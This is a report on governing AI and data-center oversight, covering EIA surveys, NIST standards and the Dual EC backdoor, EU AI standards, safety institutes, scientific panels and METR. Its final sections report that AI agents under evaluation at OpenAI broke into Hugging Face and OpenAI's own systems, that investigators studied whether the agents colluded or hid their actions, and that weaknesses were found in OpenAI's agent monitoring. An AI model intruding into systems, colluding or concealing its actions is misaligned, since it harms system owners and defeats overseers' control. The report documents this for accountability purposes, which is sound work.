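| EIA-872 (proposed) | Electricity used by US data centers | Which models they train or run |
| Form 861, with computing sites added | Electricity that utilities sell to those sites | Power generated on site; what the computing is for |
| EU data-center rules | Energy, water and waste heat at European sites | Which models they train or run |
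| EU AI Act notification | That a developer has trained, or will train, a very large model | Dangerous models trained with less computing |
| US Commerce proposal (not adopted) | Planned training runs, security and safety tests | Smaller runs; anything the developer had not tested |

The Commerce Department's reporting rule would have given the government the most information about AI, but it was also the easiest to cancel. The department was relying on a statute, the Defense Production Act, but the instruction to use it for AI came from an executive order that the next president could withdraw in a day. EIA's power to require reports from large energy users comes from an act of Congress, which a president cannot revoke. A reporting duty for AI developers would be harder to remove if Congress wrote it into law. The European Union has already put such a duty into its own law.

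### Honest answers or usable evidence

Warren and Hawley wanted the EIA survey for enforcement as well as planning. In March 2026, seven technology companies signed a pledge to pay for the power stations and grid upgrades their data centers need. The senators urged EIA to make the survey data public, and *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey* (2026), from Warren's office, presented the survey as a way to hold the companies to the pledge.

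Form EIA-872 would not show whether any one of the seven companies has kept its promise. EIA plans to publish only national totals and to collect the answers under CIPSEA, the confidentiality law that keeps such records from regulators unless the company consents.

The case for keeping survey answers secret is that it removes the motive to lie. Suppose regulators could use the survey to charge companies for grid upgrades, and a company could save $10 million by understating its electricity use. If auditors catch one false report in five, the company has an 80% chance of keeping the money, for an expected gain of $8 million. The fine would have to exceed $40 million to outweigh that gain. If nobody can use the answer against the company, it saves nothing by lying, so much smaller fines and fewer audits are enough.

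Confidentiality is harder to maintain in an industry with few large companies. Suppose three companies run all the data centers in a state and use 1,000, 300 and 20 gigawatt-hours a year. If EIA publishes the total, 1,320, the second company can subtract its own 300 and learn that its larger rival uses at most 1,020, which is within 2 percent of the true figure. To prevent this, EIA would have to withhold the state's total or combine it with a neighboring state's. Residents often most want to know how much energy a company uses in places where it dominates, but those are the first places for which a statistical agency has to suppress the data.

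EIA could have chosen a different arrangement. It publishes most Form 861 answers by utility, and for surveys outside CIPSEA it can share a company's answers with other federal agencies for official use. If EIA also publishes the new data on computing sites by utility, the figures for a utility that serves only one data center will in effect reveal how much electricity that data center uses.

Grid operators are also building registers that they can act on. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) reports that in July 2026 PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, proposed a register of large users whose power it could cut during shortages. 商傳媒 reports that federal regulators have since approved a requirement for utilities to list customers that use 50 megawatts or more. Companies have a reason to stay off such a list, but it does not depend on their honesty.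 If a company presented one 80-megawatt site as two of 40, its utility could read the meters and see that they serve the same site.

That difference suggests that regulators can safely base enforcement on facts that someone else can measure, such as the electricity that passes through a meter. Only the company knows how much of that electricity went into training a model, or what its engineers saw when they tested it. A government that wants candid answers to such questions can promise to use them only for statistics, but then it needs other evidence to penalize anyone. If it wants to use the answers for enforcement, it has to pay for inspectors who can check them.

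## Can a standards body stay trusted? NIST and the European AI standards

Inspectors can check a company's answers only if there are agreed methods of measurement, which standards bodies write. The main standards body in the United States is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which now also houses a government centre for testing AI models. NIST can't fine anyone, and private companies are mostly free to ignore its standards, so its influence depends on their trust. That trust came under threat in 1953, when a cabinet secretary dismissed its director over an unwelcome test result, and again in 2013, when leaked documents suggested that an intelligence agency had corrupted one of its standards.

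### A battery additive

NIST was called the National Bureau of Standards in 1953. The disputed product, AD-X2, was a powder that its seller, Jess Ritchie, said would prolong the life of car batteries. Many customers agreed, but they couldn't know how their batteries would have done without it, since a neglected battery can recover with slow recharging alone. The bureau could test the claim by comparing treated batteries with similar untreated ones.

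According to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024), by early 1952 several federal agencies and a congressional committee had asked for new tests of AD-X2, and 29 members of Congress had contacted the bureau about it. Allen Astin, who ran the bureau, agreed to test it again, using a procedure that Ritchie said was sure to reveal the powder's merits. Astin supervised the test himself that May, and the bureau again found the powder worthless.

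Ritchie's supporters disputed the result even though he had approved the procedure. Sinclair Weeks, the new commerce secretary, forced Astin out in March 1953, saying that the bureau had not been "sufficiently objective", according to TIME's *How many trace elements can dance on an electrode?* The historian Joseph Martin writes in *Acid Test* that Weeks saw the bureau's verdict as an attack on small business. History Today's *AD-X2* reports that employees arriving for work on 3 April found two dozen carnations at the gates, with a card in memory of Astin and the bureau's traditions. Dozens of scientific organizations condemned the dismissal. The secretary reinstated Astin within weeks, at first temporarily, and Astin stayed until 1969.

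Weeks also asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the tests. Its committee of 11 scientists called them "excellent" and AD-X2 "without merit", according to Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953). The review protected the bureau's finding, but Astin's job was already safe by then, probably because of the protests. Outsiders needed such a review because they couldn't see all the evidence. The bureau had restricted circulation of its *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), which NIST approved for public release only in 2015.

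This case shows that politics does not always prevail. Weeks dismissed the director because he wanted a different answer, and still lost. But the battery powder mattered little to the Eisenhower administration, and the government needed the bureau's scientists, who were also developing missiles for the Defense Department. When President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025 over figures that mattered much more to him, protests did not get her reinstated.

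### A random-number standard with a hidden weakness

Astin had to defend a sound result. Half a century later, NIST published a standard that deserved the suspicion it attracted.

Encryption depends on numbers that nobody else can guess. A computer produces them with a generator, a program that stores a secret number, called its state, and repeatedly uses it to compute an output and a new state. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications but also breaks other people's codes.

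Dual EC has two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians have a rule for adding such points, so sQ means Q added to itself s times. When the state is s, the generator calculates sQ and outputs most of its horizontal coordinate. It then calculates sP, whose horizontal coordinate becomes the next state. It is easy to get from s to sQ, but nobody was known to be able to get back from sQ to s, so the output should have revealed nothing useful. Suppose, however, that whoever chose the constants had picked a secret number d and set P = dQ. Then

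d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

and anyone who knows d can turn one output into the next state, and so predict every later output.

A toy version with ordinary numbers works the same way, but uses powers instead of repeated addition and keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Let Q be 5 and d be 3, so that P is 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10. If the state is 7, the generator outputs 5⁷, which leaves 17, and its next state is 10⁷, which leaves 14. An eavesdropper who sees the 17 and knows d can calculate 17³, which also leaves 14. The eavesdropper can then calculate the next output, 5¹⁴, which leaves 13, before the generator produces it.

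Anyone could find d by trial and error with numbers this small, but the real coordinates have nearly 80 digits or more. The real generator also drops 16 bits of each output, but an eavesdropper can try all 65,536 possibilities and use the next output to see which is right.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the problem at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They did not accuse anyone of knowing d, and they suggested that users could protect themselves by choosing Q at random. Dual EC was also much slower than the alternatives, and its numbers were less random (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen 2015, *Dual EC*). NIST nevertheless kept it in the standard for years.

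Outside reviewers also missed a change that made the weakness easier to exploit. In the 2006 version, the weakness was hard to exploit if users mixed extra data into the generator. NIST removed that obstacle when it changed the algorithm in March 2007. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a website on which cryptographers collected their research, dates the discovery of the change to January 2014. The text had been public throughout, but apparently nobody had compared the two versions with this attack in mind.

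In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described a secret programme to weaken commercial encryption, partly by influencing standards. Bernstein and colleagues concluded that Dual EC was part of it. Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency knows d, the number that relates the generator's constants. Researchers could still measure the danger by substituting constants whose relation they knew and attacking real software. Project Bullrun reports that some products were much easier to exploit than others, partly because of bugs in their implementations of the generator.

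The disclosures gave people a reason to doubt NIST's other standards, including sound ones. The law required NIST to consult the NSA, which employed far more cryptographers, so NIST was relying on a partner with more expertise and different aims. This would count as moral hazard in Guston's theory of delegation.

NIST advised users to stop using Dual EC within days of the reports and reopened the standard for public comment. In 2014 a panel of outside experts urged NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary. NIST removed Dual EC from the final revised standard in 2015. The next year it published the procedures it would follow when writing cryptographic standards, and it still consults the NSA.

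### Inviting rivals to attack

NIST already had a more trustworthy method. In 1997 it invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a replacement for a cipher from the 1970s. Some cryptographers distrusted the old cipher because the NSA had influenced its design. Fifteen designs qualified. Their inventors had to publish them, and each team had reason to look for flaws in the others. After two rounds of public analysis, NIST chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and in 2001 it became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The NSA is very unlikely to have planted a weakness in it, because the design came from Belgium and rival teams had spent years trying to break it.

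In 2016 the agency began a similar competition for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks by future quantum computers. It attracted 69 complete proposals and produced its first three standards in August 2024. Several candidates failed late in the process. In 2022 one researcher broke Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend on a laptop, and two others broke SIKE, which NIST was still considering, in about an hour. Cryptographers had been studying both schemes for years.

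In May 2026 NIST chose the third-round candidates in another competition, this one for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. One candidate was HAWK, whose designers included researchers at Leiden University. According to the slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), many cryptographers saw HAWK as a successor to Falcon, which NIST had already selected. But Mattsson (2026) had warned on NIST's public mailing list, in *High‑level comments on additional signature schemes*, that HAWK was less mature and relied on a less established mathematical assumption.

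On 28 July Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found while working with one researcher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK hides its key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) shows that a symmetry in this grid lets an attacker recover the key by finding the shortest steps between points in a grid with about half as many dimensions. The work needed to find them grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If an attack used to take 2¹²⁸ operations, halving the dimensions would cut it to about 2⁶⁴, or 18 billion billion times fewer.

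A cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the announcement, according to *AI Cryptanalysis / Post-Quantum Standards* (Qtonic Quantum Research Team, 2026). They could move that fast because the attack was easy to check. Anyone can run such an attack on a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the key, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog. Anthropic also announced a faster attack on a simplified version of AES, but according to the same post, outsiders find that kind of speed-up much harder to check. Neither attack affected systems in use.

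The HAWK case is good evidence for open competitions, because someone found the flaw before anyone depended on the scheme. It also shows that surviving years of human review was weaker evidence of a candidate's safety than it had seemed.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

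The companies are withholding their methods to avoid helping attackers, so most cryptographers can't check how far the weaknesses extend. Cryptographers can still try to break the post-quantum standards, because NIST published every detail of them. The companies' plans also support what they said, since they would gain nothing by rushing to adopt a standard they knew how to break.

### How European standards acquire legal force

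In Europe, standards also help determine whether a company has complied with the law. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or judges decide cases, but states many of them in general terms. For example, the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions must be "acceptable", and the Act gives no numerical limit.

European standards organizations supply the detail at the European Commission's request. The Commission then assesses each standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard gains a "presumption of conformity", which means the law treats the company as meeting the requirements the standard covers. Standards with this effect, called harmonised standards, are especially important for AI because companies can assess most high-risk systems themselves.

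The European Commission can reject a standard but can't rewrite its technical content. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had reviewed every draft AI standard in February 2025 and found problems with their scope, structure and level of detail. It also refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on managing AI, as proof of compliance, because that standard rests on a different idea of risk. A company can manage the risks to its own business well without protecting the people its system affects.

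After a standard gains legal force, a member state or the European Parliament can object to it, and the Commission can withdraw the citation that gives it that force. EU courts have also ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law. In 2024 they ruled that the public had a right to see some of the standards that the standards organizations had been selling.

### Who sits on the committee

Two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, write the AI standards through a committee called JTC 21. The committee has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). National standards bodies appoint the experts, and a company with offices in several countries can seek seats through several of these bodies.

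The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory tried to find out whom the experts work for, mostly by searching LinkedIn. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 of them:

| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

The group concluded that industry dominates the committee. One expert described people from seven countries who voiced much the same opinion and turned out to have the same line manager. The Commission disagreed, citing a questionnaire within the committee in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

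The two counts may be closer than they look. The campaigners counted consultants as part of industry. If the questionnaire counted them as independents, the campaigners' figures, counted the same way, would put industry at 38 percent. Both samples may also be unrepresentative, because people who advertise their committee work on LinkedIn or answer questionnaires may differ from those who don't.

Outsiders cannot resolve this because CEN and CENELEC do not publish the experts' affiliations. Their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal one another's identity or employer without consent, and the Commission says it has no list. The campaigners wanted the Commission to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups. The Commission replied that these rules would exclude anyone from a company that provides AI systems, and that much of the necessary expertise would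 be lost. That may justify keeping companies on the committee, but it does not explain why the public can't know which companies they are.

Groups with less money do have some influence. An association of small businesses runs the working group on risk and quality management, trade unions lead the work on inclusiveness, and the EU pays several of these groups to take part. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission, but suggested ways to make the process more transparent.

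### Why the standards are late

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2025, but the committee missed that too, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

The work had a difficult start because the Act was not yet final in May 2023. Harmonised standards had mostly dealt with product safety, so the committee had few precedents for requirements that protect fundamental rights. The committee also lacked people. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, the mathematician James Davenport, who led a working group on data and bias, asked more experts to join it and marked the section on measuring bias "help welcomed".

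In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. They asked JTC 21 to let small groups of its most active experts finish the delayed drafts. They also allowed it to publish a standard without the usual final vote if national members had already approved the draft during the public consultation. The committee would then deal with any comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A standard could therefore be published with a serious flaw that someone had already pointed out.

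The first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, 18 months after the original deadline. It covers the internal procedures by which a company makes sure that it complies with the Act. The timetable for the standards and the rules they support now includes these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2026 | Quality-management standard takes legal effect |
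| 11 November 2026 | German comment period on the risk-management draft ends |
| 30 May 2027 | Planned publication of the standard on keeping logs |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules apply to high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules apply to high-risk AI built into regulated products |

EU legislators set the last two dates in a law passed in July 2026, partly because the standards were late. The rules had been due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If the standard on logs is on time and takes as long to gain legal effect, companies will have only about three months to apply it before the first deadline.

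The risk-management standard may also leave open the hardest question, which is how much risk is acceptable. *AI Risk Management* (2026), the page for the draft on the website of DIN, the German standards body, says that companies must set objective criteria for acceptable risk but that the draft does not specify acceptable levels. One level could hardly suit both a hiring system and a medical device, and a private committee has no mandate to choose how much harm the public should tolerate. But the Act left that choice to the standard, which in its draft form leaves it to each company. Two companies could therefore accept very different risks and both gain the presumption of conformity.

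None of these standards covers the general-purpose models behind chatbots, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any that would. It instead points developers of these models to a code of practice, which does not give a presumption of conformity.

### What openness adds, and what it costs

Public challenge makes a standard more trustworthy because failed attacks are evidence that it is secure. Suppose that 20 percent of new cryptographic schemes have a serious flaw, and that each year of public scrutiny finds half of the remaining flaws. The chance that a scheme is flawed falls to about 6 percent if it survives two years, and below 2 percent if it survives four. Each extra year adds some confidence but delays the standard. Mattsson did not expect final standards from the latest signature competition until around 2030, which he thought was too late for some equipment that has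 to be secure by 2035.

Better attackers could shorten the wait. If AI models could find 90 percent of the flaws in a year, a scheme that survived one year would have about a 2 percent chance of being flawed, which is lower than it would be after three years of the older kind of scrutiny. This works only if the people who find flaws report them, and an intelligence agency that finds one may prefer to use it.

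A public consultation on a management standard provides a weaker test. Anyone who can forge HAWK's signatures proves the scheme insecure, regardless of how many designers it has or how respected they are. Someone who thinks the European draft on risk is too lenient has no comparable way to prove it, and can only submit a comment for the committee to accept or reject. The committee's membership therefore matters much more when a standard contains no claim that an outsider can disprove.

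Voluntary adoption provides another check, because companies can avoid a standard they distrust. On 2 December 2026, eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed a faster move to NIST's post-quantum standards, according to Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Their support is stronger evidence of trust than a trade association's praise, because they have their own data to protect. But voluntary adoption is slow. Many organizations had still not switched by then, more than two years after the standards became available.

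Adoption of a standard can also mislead buyers who don't know why a supplier chose it. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the security company RSA had made Dual EC the default in one of its products under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products. RSA's customers had not chosen Dual EC, and many probably did not know they were using it.

The European standards are voluntary too, but a company that ignores EN 18286 has to find another way to show that its procedures satisfy the Act. Most companies will probably adopt the standard for that reason, whether or not they think it makes their systems safer.

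## How AI safety institutes, scientific panels and outside evaluators are designed

A standard can set out how to test an AI model, but somebody has to run the test and tell governments what the result means. Five bodies, none of them regulators, now do much of this work: two government institutes, two international groups of scientists and a nonprofit called METR.

### Five bodies

Britain turned a task force with a £100 million budget into its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to ministers. Its staff test models by agreement with the developers, sometimes before release. The institute publishes research on what models can do, but it said early on that it would not declare any system safe.

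The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same month and put it inside NIST. Congress provided up to $10 million for its first year. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their major new models before and after release, and by the end of that year the two institutes had published joint reports on one model from each company. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

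The International AI Safety Report summarizes existing research for governments, which commissioned it at a summit in Britain in 2023. It does no testing of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it, and the British government pays for its secretariat. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), 96 experts worked on the first edition, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations. The writers had the final say over the text and judged for themselves which sources to trust. They did not require peer review, so they could use very recent work. A second edition appeared in February 2026.

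The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more formal basis. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General recommends 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The panel writes an annual report and shorter briefs, covers only civilian AI, and may not prescribe policy. The UN supports it from its existing budget, and governments, companies and foundations can make donations, which must be public. The first members' term runs from February 2026 to February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

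METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It depends on donations and takes no money from AI companies, although they give it extensive free access to their models. The British institute is among its supporters, and the European AI Office pays it for technical advice. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. That is about seven times what Congress gave the American institute for its first year, although METR may spread the money over several years.

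| Body | Who appoints | Who pays | Access to models | Who controls publication | Does it give a verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | UK government | Agreements with developers | The institute, within those agreements | Reports what models can do; does not certify them |
| US CAISI | Commerce Department | Congress, through NIST | Agreements with developers; public downloads of open models | The government, within those agreements | Reports and compares results; does not approve models |
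| International AI Safety Report | Chair and writers chosen for the project; governments nominate advisers | UK government | None of its own | The writers | Summarizes evidence; recommends no policy |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | UN budget and public donations | None of its own | The panel | Gives scientific judgments; may not prescribe policy |
| METR | METR itself | Donations and some government money | Agreements with developers, case by case | METR, but a company may be able to redact | Gives its own view of the risk, with no legal force |

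### How governments approve the IPCC's summaries

People often compare the UN panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), as the United Nations University (2025) notes, and several proposals for AI bodies borrow from its procedure. The IPCC produces a major report in these steps:

1. Governments agree on the outline, which settles the questions the scientists will answer.
2. Governments and other organizations nominate experts. A bureau of scientists picks the authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, disciplines and sexes.
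3. Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks according to an older text of the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication*. Experts and governments then review the second. Two or three review editors for each chapter check that the authors have responded to the comments.
4. Governments comment on a draft summary for policymakers.
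5. Delegates from the member governments meet to approve the summary line by line. The scientists can refuse any change that misrepresents the evidence.
6. Governments accept the full report without going through it line by line. Acceptance, the IPCC (2024) explains, means they consider it a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view". After that, the authors can make only minor corrections and changes that keep the report consistent with the summary.

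When authors can't agree, they describe the disagreement or express their uncertainty in words with fixed meanings, rather than voting. For example, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent.

Line-by-line approval makes the summary hard for a government to disown, because its own delegate agreed to every sentence. It is also slow, because the IPCC's 195 member governments work by consensus and one objection can hold up a sentence. If each government had only a 0.1 percent chance of objecting to any given sentence, about 18 percent of sentences would draw an objection, or 53 in a summary of 300. Chiew (2014) reported in *IPCC approves summary for policymakers, reserves on full scientific report on adaptation* that one such meeting ran nearly a day over.

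Governments can also use the meeting to remove what embarrasses them. In April 2014 they edited the summary on cutting emissions to remove figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The material stayed in the underlying report, which far fewer officials read.

### What the AI panels copied

Before the UN panel existed, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a milder version of government approval in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, a paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A committee of experts would draft the annual report, and a separate advisory council could review it and add footnotes. A government that disliked a finding could then record its objection without deleting the finding.

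Under the General Assembly's terms, governments appoint the UN AI panel's members and hear from its co-chairs up to twice a year, but they do not approve its text. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute over governments' role in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). His side wanted governments to have a limited channel for guiding the panel and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

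This independence has let the panel work quickly. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The IPCC takes six or seven years to produce a full set of reports. But no government is committed to the panel's wording, and the United States, which has the most powerful AI companies, has rejected the panel altogether. An American representative quoted by the Inquirer said the country would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and criticized the selection of members as opaque. Secretary-General António Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, but that figure doesn't explain why the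 40 members were chosen.

The panel's independence from companies is less certain. Candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not say which conflicts disqualify them. Oweke points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. The resolution also does not say how the panel would make its own rules, whereas the IPCC's member governments decide its rules. A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report still did not explain how the panel secures its independence.

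The Assembly's one strong remaining power over the panel is that it can reconsider the panel's terms of reference during the session that begins in September 2027, well before the first members finish serving.

### A conference that would lead the search for consensus

Before the UN panel existed, Bommasani wanted researchers to organize their own version of the IPCC process through NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in person in 2024. He thought the International AI Safety Report gathered evidence well but was not designed to resolve disagreements, and that the governments' AI summits were too political to resolve them.

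He proposed some inexpensive trials. NeurIPS could set up a standing working group, invite papers that weigh conflicting evidence, and hold debates on disputed questions, surveying the researchers before and after. Two of his suggested topics were which tests of AI models are trustworthy, and whether the computing power used in training is a good way to decide which models a law should cover. Regulators have to write rules on both even though researchers disagree about them.

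AI companies help pay for NeurIPS, and many of their staff attend. Bommasani thought the conference could manage the resulting conflicts of interest with rules like those it uses for reviewing papers. That seems optimistic, since a reviewer can step aside from a friend's paper more easily than a whole field can step aside from its main employer. NeurIPS also answers only to researchers, so governments would not have helped choose its questions and would not feel much obligation to use the answers.

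Bommasani takes seriously an objection that critics had already made to the IPCC, that seeking consensus favours outcomes everyone can quantify. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range excluded any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow, because scientists knew too little to estimate it. The IPCC acknowledged this in its summary, but a reader who took away only the range would have missed the outcome that worried many glaciologists most.

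The problem could be worse for AI, because experts disagree most about the extreme risks. Suppose eight of ten experts put the chance that a model is dangerous at 1 percent and the other two put it at 30 percent. All ten could sign a statement that the chance is at least 1 percent, but their average is 6.8 percent. If releasing a dangerous model would do 19 times as much harm as blocking a safe one, a government should block the release when the chance is above 5 percent. It would therefore allow the release if it used the agreed figure, but not if it used the average. Officials should at least know that the two worried experts exist, even though they may be wrong, and Bommasani's surveys would be more useful for this than an agreed text.

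### New names and new missions

The two government institutes had their first serious test of independence in 2025. In February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in his institute's name. It would concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and serious crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "Safety" from the American institute's name, complaining that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The renamed institute, CAISI, was to be the industry's main government contact for testing. It would also examine foreign models for security flaws and resist what the administration saw as burdensome regulation abroad.

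Neither minister had to suppress a finding or ask a legislature for permission, because the institutes, unlike the Energy Information Administration, had no statute defining their purpose.

Both institutes continued much of their technical work. They still tested whether models could help people build weapons or break into computers, and the British one kept studying how developers might lose control of AI. This shows that a testing team's expertise can survive a change of government priorities. It is weak evidence of independence, though, because both governments still wanted that work. The British institute's research on bias suggests less independence, because the institute stopped focusing on it when the government no longer wanted it.

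CAISI's choice of what to evaluate also suited the administration. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones, and Lutnick cited the result to warn against foreign AI. The measurements may well be right, and outsiders can repeat the tests because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. That is seldom possible when an institute examines an unreleased American model under a confidential agreement. But outsiders can check only the tests that an institute chose to run and publish.

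### Six days at OpenAI

METR does not answer to a government minister, but it depends on companies for access. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were not audits. It had done them under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies.

METR got better terms in 2026. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail.

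The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added by OpenAI. These covered what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, although agents compromised OpenAI's own systems after that. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, so they could not vouch for it.

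The first visit was planned for two days. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a much fuller set, about 1,300 transcripts in total. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not run the model behind about 95 percent of the activity. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers as well.

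The three investigators had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left much of the reading to AI agents. The agents ran mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken a small part in the attack. METR warned that the agents made mistakes and tended to interpret events from the attackers' point of view. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.

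OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except the general terms of the agreement. The private version of the report had more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. It also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators changed some passages in response. In return, the investigators could tell readers whether the redactions mattered. The first page states that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers have to trust METR on this, but OpenAI could not remove anything important without readers learning that something was missing.

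METR acknowledged that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and said this concern had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though not its main conclusions. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* at the online forum LessWrong refused to call such a report independent, because OpenAI could cut text and withhold future access. Another replied that OpenAI had at least let the team return for more data. Both were right about the facts. The Harvard researchers had weaker rights than OpenAI, since they could comment on the Health Effects Institute's reanalysis but not edit it.

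METR does not seem to have lost access because of the report. In October, it published several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, which a METR employee and a Redwood employee had found after three weeks of testing. A company that wanted only praise would be unlikely to allow that. Outsiders cannot tell how much harsher a report would have to be before METR lost access.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI did not depend on such invitations. In September it issued a brief on the same incident, and *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the findings. The panel said that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", but it did not predict a severe loss of control. The cybersecurity finding concerned OpenAI's safeguards, which METR had agreed not to address. However,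 the panel has no power to collect evidence, so it must rely on what companies and their chosen investigators disclose. Its briefs also get less scientific review than its annual reports, according to Oweke.

### Licensing evaluators

A law could give outside evaluators rights that a company can't withdraw. The VET AI Act, which Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced in 2024, would be a modest step in that direction. It would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for checking AI systems, and an advisory committee would recommend requirements for certifying evaluators. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues described in December 2026 are more ambitious because each would create a regulator. Unless that regulator tests every model itself, it will have to decide whose tests to accept, which it could do by licensing evaluators.

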